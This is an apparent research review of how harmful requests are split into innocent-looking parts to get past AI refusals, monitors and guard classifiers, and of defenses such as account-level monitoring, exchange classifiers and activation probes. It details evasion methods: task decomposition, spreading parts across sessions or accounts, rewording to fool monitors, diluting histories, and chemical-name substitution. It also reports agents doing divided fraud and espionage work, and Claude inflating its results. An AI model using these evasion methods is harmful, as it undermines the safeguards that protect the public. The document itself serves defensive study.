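In a treasure hunt, for example, a teacher has hidden a prize in one of 64 lockers, and her helpers may talk about anything except where it is. A pupil asks one helper whether the teacher borrowed the stepladder, another which corridor she came from, and so on. Each question sounds like small talk, but each answer rules out half of the remaining lockers, so after six answers the pupil can find the prize. None of the helpers has broken the rule. Even a helper who knew the hiding place could hardly refuse every question related to it, because someone might ask for an innocent reason, such as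 a caretaker who wants the stepladder back.

### What permitted answers add up to

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, worked out a theory of such cases. Developers usually test a model by checking whether any single output is forbidden. That check would find nothing wrong in the treasure hunt, so Glukhov and colleagues measure what the user learns instead. If a user gives the forbidden answer a probability of $p_0$ before a conversation and $p_1$ after it, the leakage in bits is

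$$p_1\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The first answer the pupil gets raises the probability of the right locker from 1/64 to 1/32, which leaks 0.03 bits. The sixth raises it from 1/2 to 1, which leaks a whole bit, and all six together leak 6 bits. A helper who hears only one question can't tell whether his answer will reveal almost nothing or identify the locker.

Suppose a developer could guarantee that no single answer ever leaks more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the user already knows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that $k$ answers then leak at most

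$$k\varepsilon+D,$$

where $D$ depends on how the answers are related and is zero in simple cases such as the treasure hunt. There, $\varepsilon$ is 1 bit and the limit for six answers is 6 bits, exactly what the pupil gets. A limit on single answers therefore protects a secret only if it gets stricter as the number of questions grows.

The paper describes a defense that stays within such a limit by withholding answers at random. Keeping the pupil's total below 1 bit would require each helper to leak at most one-sixth of a bit and ignore five questions out of six. The caretaker would also get an answer to only one question in six. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit on how useful any such defense can be to honest users who want related information.

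Nobody could run this defense as described, because it requires a list of all the forbidden questions and an estimate of what every possible attacker already knows. The proofs also concern the worst case, and most users don't ask six well-chosen questions. But the proofs show that the problem isn't just poor training, because a model that judged each answer perfectly by the usual standard could still reveal the whole secret.

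The team also tried the attack on questions from WMDP-Bio that Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard classifier, had flagged as unsafe. A small model, Mistral 7B, sent related questions to a larger model and combined the answers, while Llama Guard checked every question and answer. The average leakage was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method. The divided questions also triggered the guard less often, 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak method. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage was small enough to be due to chance.

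### How often divided tasks get through

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, looked for questions that an attacker would need a strong model to answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. Weak models usually got these wrong, safety-trained Claude models refused them, and several strong models that did not refuse them agreed on the answers. The models' agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, and 50 questions is a small test.

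A 7-billion-parameter model then divided each question, sent the parts to a stronger model and assembled an answer from the replies. The table shows the share of questions the attacker got right.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
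| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the questions helped most against GPT-5, which resisted both direct questions and jailbreaks but answered 48.3 percent of the parts. Dividing harmless questions that a model would answer directly made the results worse, so the attack seems to work by avoiding refusals rather than by giving the models more time to reason.

The small model could divide these questions usefully without knowing the answers, and it got better at this after training only on harmless exam questions. Asking the right questions evidently takes less expertise than answering them. But multiple-choice questions include the possible answers, so these results don't show that an amateur could plan a long laboratory project this way.

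In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents, which are models that can operate software. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with invoices or falsifying an audit trail, set in a simulated office network. They used GPT-4o to divide the tasks into six parts on average, with the aim of keeping each operation separate from the details that made it harmful. The agents received either a whole task or one part at a time, with their conversation history cleared after each part.

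Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3 and 96.4 percent of the whole tasks. When given the parts separately, they refused at least one part in only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of tasks. If refusals of different parts were independent, the refusal rate per part would be roughly 1 to 3 percent. These six agents fully completed between 42.7 and 68.3 percent of the divided tasks, compared with at most 2.8 percent of the whole ones. Their failures were mostly due to mistakes with the software.

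These agents reliably refused the whole tasks, so they must have known what fraud and sabotage are. Three guard classifiers also labeled about 97 percent of the parts harmless, and human judgments on a sample of 150 parts agreed with the guards' labels at least 94 percent of the time. People know what invoice fraud is too, but they had no more reason than the agents to object when they saw only one part.

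Filtering would affect the two kinds of task differently. The office tasks required only ordinary computer skills, which no developer would want to remove. The biology attack relied on the strong model's knowledge, and Brown and colleagues found that their divided questions looked much like ordinary WMDP questions to a language model. O'Brien and colleagues' filters lowered scores on that kind of question. A hazard-filtered model might therefore fail to recognize the purpose of the divided questions, as an unfiltered one does, but answer them less well. This is a guess, because nobody has tried the attack on a filtered model.

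### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

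The operators deceived Claude in two ways. They told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing, a real job that involves attacking computer systems with the owner's permission. They also built a program that divided the campaign into technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The program kept track of the overall attack and collected the results, so the agents didn't have the wider context.

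Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, at times making several requests per second. The people running the campaign chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it.

Anthropic says the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. The company doesn't say which signal led to the detection or how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified the affected organizations. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping early detection systems.

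This account comes from the company whose product was misused and doesn't include the underlying conversations, so outsiders can't check how innocent the separate tasks looked. If it is broadly right, it is weak evidence that a model must know about a hazard to refuse requests about it. Claude knew enough about hacking to do most of the attackers' work, but it was deceived about who had authorized that work, and no text about hacking could have corrected that. A model without knowledge of hacking would presumably have been just as easy to deceive but much less useful to the attackers.

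Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

### Monitors that follow a whole sequence

The obvious remedy for missing context is to supply it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 records of agents at work. The monitor is a separate language model that rates how suspicious the agent's conduct is on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10 percent of harmless records. The records on decomposition include 582 harmful tasks, each divided into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones.

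Google's Gemma 4, used as the monitor, caught 78.4 percent of the harmful records when it checked one agent message at a time and 95.6 percent when it checked each new message together with everything before it. The single-message rate is surprisingly high for an attack that is supposed to hide harm by dividing it into parts. But in many of these records the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end, so the parts were evidently less well disguised than those in DecompBench.

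Even a 10 percent false alarm rate is a lot for a company with millions of users. If one sequence in a thousand were harmful, the share of correct alarms would be only

$$\frac{0.956\times 1}{0.956\times 1+0.10\times 999}\approx 0.9\%.$$

A human reviewer would have to go through more than a hundred flagged sequences to find one real attack.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when the first alarm came, counting it as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. The full-sequence monitor's first alarm was well timed in only 16.6 percent of harmful records, and the best setup's in 49.5 percent. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no harm in itself. An early alarm still stops an attack, but a monitor that reacts to preparation will also interrupt honest users.

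Most of the monitor models also flagged 28 to 48 percent of the records in which the agent refused the first harmful step. Nothing remained to stop in these records, and the monitors had been told to judge only the agent's actions. They seem to have responded partly to how harmful the subject sounded. However, the records are synthetic, and Gemma wrote all of the agents' messages and simulated their tools.

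Newer models can connect messages very accurately when they have the full transcript. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra identified the exact set of planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 conversations it analyzed, but refused to analyze the other 741. The planted messages were meant to mislead groups of AI agents, so the result may not apply to a human user who hides his purpose. The refusals also show that a safety-trained model used as a monitor may refuse to examine the evidence.

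### Following an account across sessions

An attacker can defeat a monitor that covers only one conversation at a time by requesting each part in a new conversation. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this helps attackers, using nine commercial models and two harmful tasks, one in phishing and one involving an incendiary device. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the components on an expert's list. The average success rate was 18.7 percent when all the parts came in one prompt, 26 percent when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4 percent when each had its own conversation. Some models, including GPT-5.4, did not become noticeably more vulnerable.

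Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies watch for this. *The Violation State* (2026) reports no sign that ChatGPT treated an account more cautiously after 30 conversations that broke its copyright rules. OpenAI could be tracking accounts without visible warnings, over longer periods, or only for more serious offenses. Anthropic did examine whole accounts when it investigated the espionage campaign, but only after the activity had attracted attention.

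An attacker can evade an account-level monitor that checks only a user's most recent requests by sending many harmless questions after the revealing ones. Brown and colleagues instead stored up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400 and had a classifier judge them together. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

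On single parts of divided questions, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. Giving the trained guard the stored requests raised its AUC only to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a much larger general model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The method adds fairly little computation because it needs only one extra run of the classifier for each new request. But every classifier the team tried still raised many false alarms when enough harmless questions were mixed in.

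*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of presenting many sessions to the same monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were two sets of attacks. One kept its original wording, while in the other a stronger model had reworded the suspicious sessions so that, where possible, each looked harmless by itself. There were also harmless scenarios, which involved either routine work or work that superficially resembled an attack.

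| What the monitor received | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms, routine work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 100% | 53.8% | 21.4% | 64.3% |
| Every message, in order | 88.5% | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 50 selected messages | 96.2% | 73.1% | 0% | 21.4% |

The single-session monitor scored low on the reworded attacks, as expected, because the rewording targeted it. Supplying every message did no better, even though all of them fit easily into the model's input. A few revealing messages are apparently easy to miss among hundreds of ordinary ones, and selecting 50 messages helped.

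Selection also requires extra computation, because models can reuse earlier computation only for text that hasn't changed, and on average only about 44 percent of the selected list stayed in place from one check to the next. The test is also small. Each set has 26 attacks and 14 scenarios of each harmless kind, so one scenario changes a false alarm rate by about seven percentage points. Azarafrooz, who works at a security company, presents the test as a first look at the problem, not a ranking of products.

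Isak and Dressman keep a record of what a user has obtained, regardless of what he says it is for. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a language model goes through the assistant's answers and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The program then combines the sessions,

$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_n,$$

so that a component counts as present if it appeared in any of them. It flags the user once $V$ covers a chosen share of some attack's list.

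An expert might list four components for tarvelin, the invented beetle poison: a supply of wing cases, extraction in oil, removal of the oil, and a test of strength. A session about buying wing cases is recorded as (1,0,0,0), one about a birthday poem as (0,0,0,0), and one about extraction and filtering as (0,1,1,0). Combined, they give (1,1,1,0), or three of the four components. A hundred more poems would leave this record unchanged, so it is much harder to dilute with harmless requests than a list of recent messages.

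On 336 test scenarios, the component record caught 75.0 percent of attacks, compared with 44.6 percent for a monitor that judged each session separately and 72.0 percent for one that selected the 20 most suspicious messages. For all three, about 95 percent of alarms or slightly more were correct. Isak and Dressman describe the amount of computing required as moderate. The component record's small advantage over selection grew when the attacker flooded the history with copies of his own messages. With 25 copies, the component record caught 66 percent of attacks and selection caught 43 percent.

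Account-level monitoring depends on identifying which sessions belong to the same person. An attacker can open several accounts or send different parts to different companies, and neither Brown and colleagues nor Isak and Dressman tested a defense against either tactic. Linking accounts through payment details or devices might help, with some loss of privacy. People can run a downloaded open-weight model without an account, so this kind of monitoring doesn't cover it.

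### When only an expert would recognize where the steps lead

More context helps only if whoever receives it can interpret it. Anyone who sees all the parts of an invoice fraud together can probably work out what is going on. But a monitor that had never encountered the poison tarvelin might read all the sessions on it and conclude that the user was making green dye, because filtering its training data is likely to have removed the link between the steps and the poison.

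A rough calculation shows how context and knowledge interact. Let $s$ be the share of divided attacks in which enough parts reach the monitor together, and $r$ the share of those that it recognizes. The monitor catches $s\times r$ of all divided attacks. Suppose $r$ is 90 percent for an expert monitor and 30 percent for an ignorant one (both numbers are invented).

| Attacks with enough parts in view ($s$) | Caught by expert monitor | Caught by ignorant monitor |
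|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 72% | 24% |

Ignorance of the hazard reduces performance by only three percentage points when monitors rarely receive the parts together, but by 48 points when they usually do. Better monitoring across sessions would therefore make hazard knowledge more valuable, so the critics' argument could become stronger as safeguards improve.

The results of Brown and colleagues fit this pattern. Llama 3 70B did no better than the trained Llama Guard on single requests, and did clearly better only when it was given a user's most suspicious requests together. But the larger model also reasons better in general, so the difference may have little to do with knowledge of biology. A cleaner test would give complete sequences of requests to two monitors that differ only in whether their pretraining data included the hazard. Some sequences would lead to a harm that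 anyone would recognize, and others to a harm that only a specialist would recognize. If the critics are right, the monitor trained without the hazard should do worse than the other only on the specialist sequences.

In Isak and Dressman's system, experts list the necessary links, and a general-purpose model only has to match answers to the entries on that list. A company could run such a system around a hazard-filtered model without teaching that model anything about the hazard. However, the system can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed, and a detailed list for a real weapon would itself need protection.

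Within a single conversation, the answering model has all the parts, so its ignorance of a hazard could affect whether it recognizes the harmful task. Isak and Dressman found that their attacks succeeded least often when everything came in one prompt, and they suspect that the models could then recognize the combined task. Phishing and incendiary devices are familiar enough that almost any model could recognize them. If a hazard is missing from a filtered model's training data, the model might be no better at recognizing the task when all the steps are in one prompt than when each is in a separate session.

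## Guard classifiers that know the hazard, placed around a model that does not

One model can answer users while another recognizes dangerous requests. A company could filter a hazard out of the training data for the first model, the generator, and add a guard classifier that has learned about the hazard. The generator's lack of knowledge would limit what it could reveal, and the guard would catch dangerous requests that the generator failed to recognize.

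Companies already run guard classifiers that know about hazards, but mostly around models that also know a good deal about them. The evidence about the guards themselves is therefore much better than the evidence about pairing them with a model that lacks this knowledge.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks how long to soak marsh beetle wing cases in warm oil, the question that only someone who knows the link to tarvelin would find alarming. In a typical system, it goes through up to four steps:

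1. Request check: the guard scores the question before the generator answers. A guard trained on the link could stop it here.
2. Generation: if the score is low enough, the generator starts to write.
3. Answer check: the guard scores the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.
4. Escalation: if either score is suspicious but not decisive, a slower and more expensive model reads the whole exchange and makes the decision.

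The answer check works a little differently around a filtered generator, which may make up a recipe. A guard judges whether text resembles harmful text, not whether the recipe works, so it would probably block a false recipe too. That would protect anyone who might have tried it, and people nearby. Accurate advice about warm oil is harder to catch at this stage because it reads like instructions for a craft project.

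### Classifiers trained on examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, wrote requests and answers in each category. The team then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and fine-tuned language models on them. One classifier checks requests, and another scores the answer after every token.

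The hazard knowledge in such a guard comes from the people who write the constitution, the helpful-only model, and the pretraining of the model that becomes the guard. A company with only a hazard-filtered model would have trouble producing the training examples, because a helpful-only version of that model would make up the chemistry. The company would need access to an unfiltered model, or experts willing to write thousands of examples by hand.

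Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten of its test questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but no one got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product.

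A later version, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical weapons questions, was far more practical. It blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, while the model's own refusal training blocked 14 percent. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. The jailbreak attempts were thousands of variations on ten questions, so they tested resistance to disguised requests much more thoroughly than coverage of chemistry.

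Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers. The attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against the helpful-only model and 14 percent against the model with refusal training. Adding the request check to the model with refusal training lowered this to 2 percent, and adding the answer check lowered it to 0.5 percent. Refusal training thus did very little against these attacks, so a filtered generator would lose little protection by having weak refusals. However, the testers had written their prompts to get past a model with refusal training, and the team did not test the guards around the helpful-only model.

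In terms of the earlier formula, a guard adds a factor $g$, the share of the generator's missed requests that the guard also misses:

$$H=m\times g\times u.$$

In the invented figures, when the prompt includes a document, the ignorant model gives harmful help on 21 percent of dangerous requests and the knowing model on 4.5 percent. If $g$ is 5 percent for both, these rates fall to about 1 percent and 0.2 percent. The ignorant model is still worse, but by less than one request in a hundred. $g$ might also be lower for the ignorant model, because some of the requests it misses are plain ones that any informed guard would catch, whereas requests that get past a knowing model are more likely to be well disguised.

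Some disguised questions got past the prototype. For example, testers turned a question about extracting the toxin ricin into one about getting protein out of bean mash. The new question is similar to the one about wing cases, and the guard let it through even though the guard's underlying model presumably knows where ricin comes from. Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers obtained through such disguises were much less useful than their scores suggested.

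### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless terms, such as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer. Anthropic therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request.

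The table compares four versions of the system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
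| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute savings come from escalation. In the last version, a probe on the generator's activations scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. If the first system in the table used about as much compute as the one from 2025, the last adds less than 1 percent to the compute needed to run the generator.

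The security figures are less certain. The fourth system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, where we would expect 1.7 at the third system's rate, so the result doesn't show that the fourth is safer. The three newer systems together had 8 in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. That suggests a real improvement, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

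Attacks that evade a guard also tend to make the generator's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. A filtered generator would have less knowledge of the hazard for an attack to degrade, but it would need the same general ability to decode a scrambled request. The disguise might also introduce errors into whatever it took from a supplied document.

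### A nuclear classifier based on a government list

Most companies have no experts on nuclear weapons, and much of what the experts know is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which spent a year testing Claude models in a secure setting. The agency then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, in a form it could legally share with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier. The knowledge in this classifier is roughly at the link level of the tarvelin example, since the indicators describe warning signs without explaining how to build anything.

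The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful test prompts and raised no false alarms. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, all of them synthetic. Overall accuracy was 96.2 percent, which makes it possible to work out the share $s$ of prompts that were harmful, because all the errors were missed harmful prompts:

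$$0.052\,s=0.038,\quad\text{so}\quad s\approx 0.73.$$

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. The classifier wrongly flagged none of them, but with so few prompts, its actual false alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent, which would be unacceptable in a product. So the test couldn't show that the classifier was precise enough for real traffic.

The classifier was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic when Anthropic announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It raised false alarms on that traffic, including some on conversations about current events in the Middle East. A second system that summarizes several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic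 gives no rates for real traffic.

### Reasoning models that read a policy

A guard can also receive its rules when it judges a request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about whether the content violates the policy, and give a verdict. A company can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

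This puts part of the hazard knowledge in the policy. A rule against "help with making poisons" covers a request that names tarvelin only if the guard has already learned that tarvelin is a poison. To catch the wing-case question, the guard must have learned the link in pretraining, or the policy must spell it out. A company that runs the guard on its own servers can keep such a policy secret.

The published accuracy figures look low because the test is strict. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if every verdict was right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3 percent, the original gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5 percent, and an internal tool called Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent. If each item had five policies and errors were independent,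 46.3 percent would mean about 86 percent accuracy per policy. On two public content moderation datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 82.9 and 79.3 percent. None of these results is specifically about weapons.

These guards are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, whose pretraining data OpenAI had filtered to remove hazardous biology, so they have somewhat reduced knowledge of one of the hazards a company might want them to catch. Testing the two guards on disguised biology requests, once with a general policy and once with a detailed one, would show how much a written policy can make up for missing knowledge.

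OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total computation in some recent launches. For biology, it first runs a small, fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation is about the subject, and sends the conversations that are to Safety Reasoner. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so a company that worries mainly about a few well-understood weapons might do better with such a classifier.

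### Probes on the generator's own activations

A probe needs almost no extra computation because the generator has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Training one is awkward, though, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may open with the same innocent question and only later diverge, and ordinary training would push the probe to call the shared opening 50 percent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens at a time, giving $\bar z_t$ at token $t$, and weight each token's contribution to the loss by

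$$\omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

The training then concentrates on the passages that look most harmful, and the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the best probe, slightly more than against the fine-tuned Haiku classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. But the two made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

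*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team compared many kinds of probe with language models prompted to judge the request. The table shows a simple linear probe, the probe the team selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge.

| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
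|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: attacks that build up over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
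| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so one malicious sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code barely changes the result. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This fixed the problem with long prompts but did little to stop attacks disguised as stories, more than 40% of which still got past the probe.

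Probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models. Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Flash only the cases the probe was unsure about. One such combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, and OpenAI says it added activation-based classifiers to its defenses against cyber misuse with GPT-5.6.

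### Probes on a filtered generator

A probe that reads the generator's activations needs the least compute of the guards, but it may be the least suitable for a hazard-filtered generator, because it can only use distinctions that those activations contain. Given the question about wing cases, a filtered generator presumably represents a beetle, some oil and a length of time, but nothing that connects them to a poison. With enough labeled examples, the probe could learn to react to beetles and oil together. It would then work like a keyword filter and would probably miss a new route to the same poison.

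Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on a hazard-filtered generator. The closest evidence is mildly encouraging. Rathi and Radford's probes recognized medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could learn to single out biothreat text through circuit breaking. But both results are about recognizing a subject, and a guard also has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones within it. This seems to be the difficult part even when the generator knows the field. Google's selected probe raised almost ten times as many false alarms on harmless security questions as on ordinary prompts.

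A weak probe would also limit the classifier behind it, which takes more compute and only gets the exchanges the probe passes on. If the probe passes on a share $r_1$ of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches a share $r_2$ of those, the system catches a share $r_1\times r_2$ of all harmful exchanges. Suppose $r_2$ is 95 percent and filtering lowers $r_1$ from 99 to 80 percent (invented figures). The system's detection rate would drop from 94 to 76 percent, although the classifier is as good as before.

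The company could compensate by having the probe pass more traffic to the second stage. That stage uses almost all of the system's compute, so passing on twice as much traffic would nearly double the compute the guard needs, though that amount is very small to begin with. The company could also fit the probe to a small unfiltered model that processes the text alongside the generator, which would take roughly as much compute as running a separate text classifier.

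Researchers could test this with fairly little compute by training the same kind of probe on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, using the same labeled requests, and setting each probe's threshold so that 0.1 percent of harmless requests triggered an alarm. They could then compare how many harmful requests each probe missed, counting requests that name a pathogen separately from those that only describe steps. If the probes did equally well on requests that name a pathogen, but the filtered model's probe did worse on those that only describe steps, the filtered model's lack of knowledge would have weakened the guard on the requests where that model most needs one.

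### False alarms when misuse is rare

As with the monitors of whole sequences, most of a guard's alarms will be false if misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its guard has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

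$$\frac{95}{95+10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%.$$

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 49% |

Raising recall to 100 percent would add only five correct alarms, so nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms on harmless traffic. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds accordingly, weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

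The harm from 10,000 false alarms depends on what the company does with them. If the guard only blocks an answer, a user has to rephrase a question or go elsewhere in one exchange out of a thousand. If the company bans users or reports them to the police on the strength of one alarm, it will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. A second check, like the one that cleared the conversations about the Middle East, can help a lot. If it kept 95 percent of the correct alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, about 90 correct and 100 false alarms would remain. The result would be worse if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

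The false alarms also mostly affect people who work on subjects close to the hazard, such as chemists and network engineers. OpenAI warned when it announced its Astra model that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Filtering the generator's training data could ease this a little. In the earlier invented example, an unfiltered model gives useful answers to 80 percent of the dangerous requests it doesn't refuse, and a filtered model to 5 percent. A guard around the filtered model could therefore let through sixteen times as many dangerous requests for the same harm. The company could then raise the blocking threshold and wrongly block fewer chemists. But with a document in the prompt, the filtered model gives useful answers to 70 percent, and the guard has to be about as strict as before. It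 might make sense to use a lower threshold only for prompts with long technical passages, though that would annoy researchers who paste in papers.

A guard with 95 percent recall per request may stop fewer than 95 percent of attackers, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the guard, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed would be $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and 19 blocked requests from one account should attract attention.

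### Detecting a hazard without being able to explain it

Ideally, the guard would be able to recognize the hazard but contain no other information about it. A classifier can detect things it can't explain, as spam filters do, and a linear probe is just a list of weights with no recipe in it. But the probes from Anthropic and Google use the activations of large models that may well be able to explain the hazard, and Anthropic's text classifiers started out as general-purpose Claude models. Their success is therefore little evidence of how well a guard without that knowledge would work.

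Two cases come closer. The nuclear indicators show that experts can share some of the knowledge needed to recognize a hazard while keeping the rest classified. The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' data filter was built from a model that isn't designed to write text. Any developer who filters pretraining data with a classifier therefore already has a starting point for a guard, though it would need further training because chat messages look very different from scientific papers.

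A classifier that knows less may still be worse at detecting unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. Among the request classifiers, the larger ones also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack absent from the training data. Larger models generally know more, but they are also better at reading ciphers and foreign languages, so these results don't show that hazard knowledge made them more robust.

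### What a thief could do with the guard

If only the generator's training data was filtered, a stolen guard may be more dangerous than a stolen generator. A classifier fine-tuned from a full language model probably keeps much of that model's knowledge, and a thief could fine-tune it to write answers again. Sharma and colleagues even kept some next-token prediction in the training of their answer classifier, to regularize it. A thief who took only a probe's weights would learn almost nothing about weapons.

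An attacker who stole any guard could privately test disguised requests until one got past it. If the guard were a probe, the attacker would also need the generator. Attackers might also target the training data, since the harmful examples written by a helpful-only model are dangerous questions with detailed answers. These could be more useful to a poisoner than the classifier trained on them.

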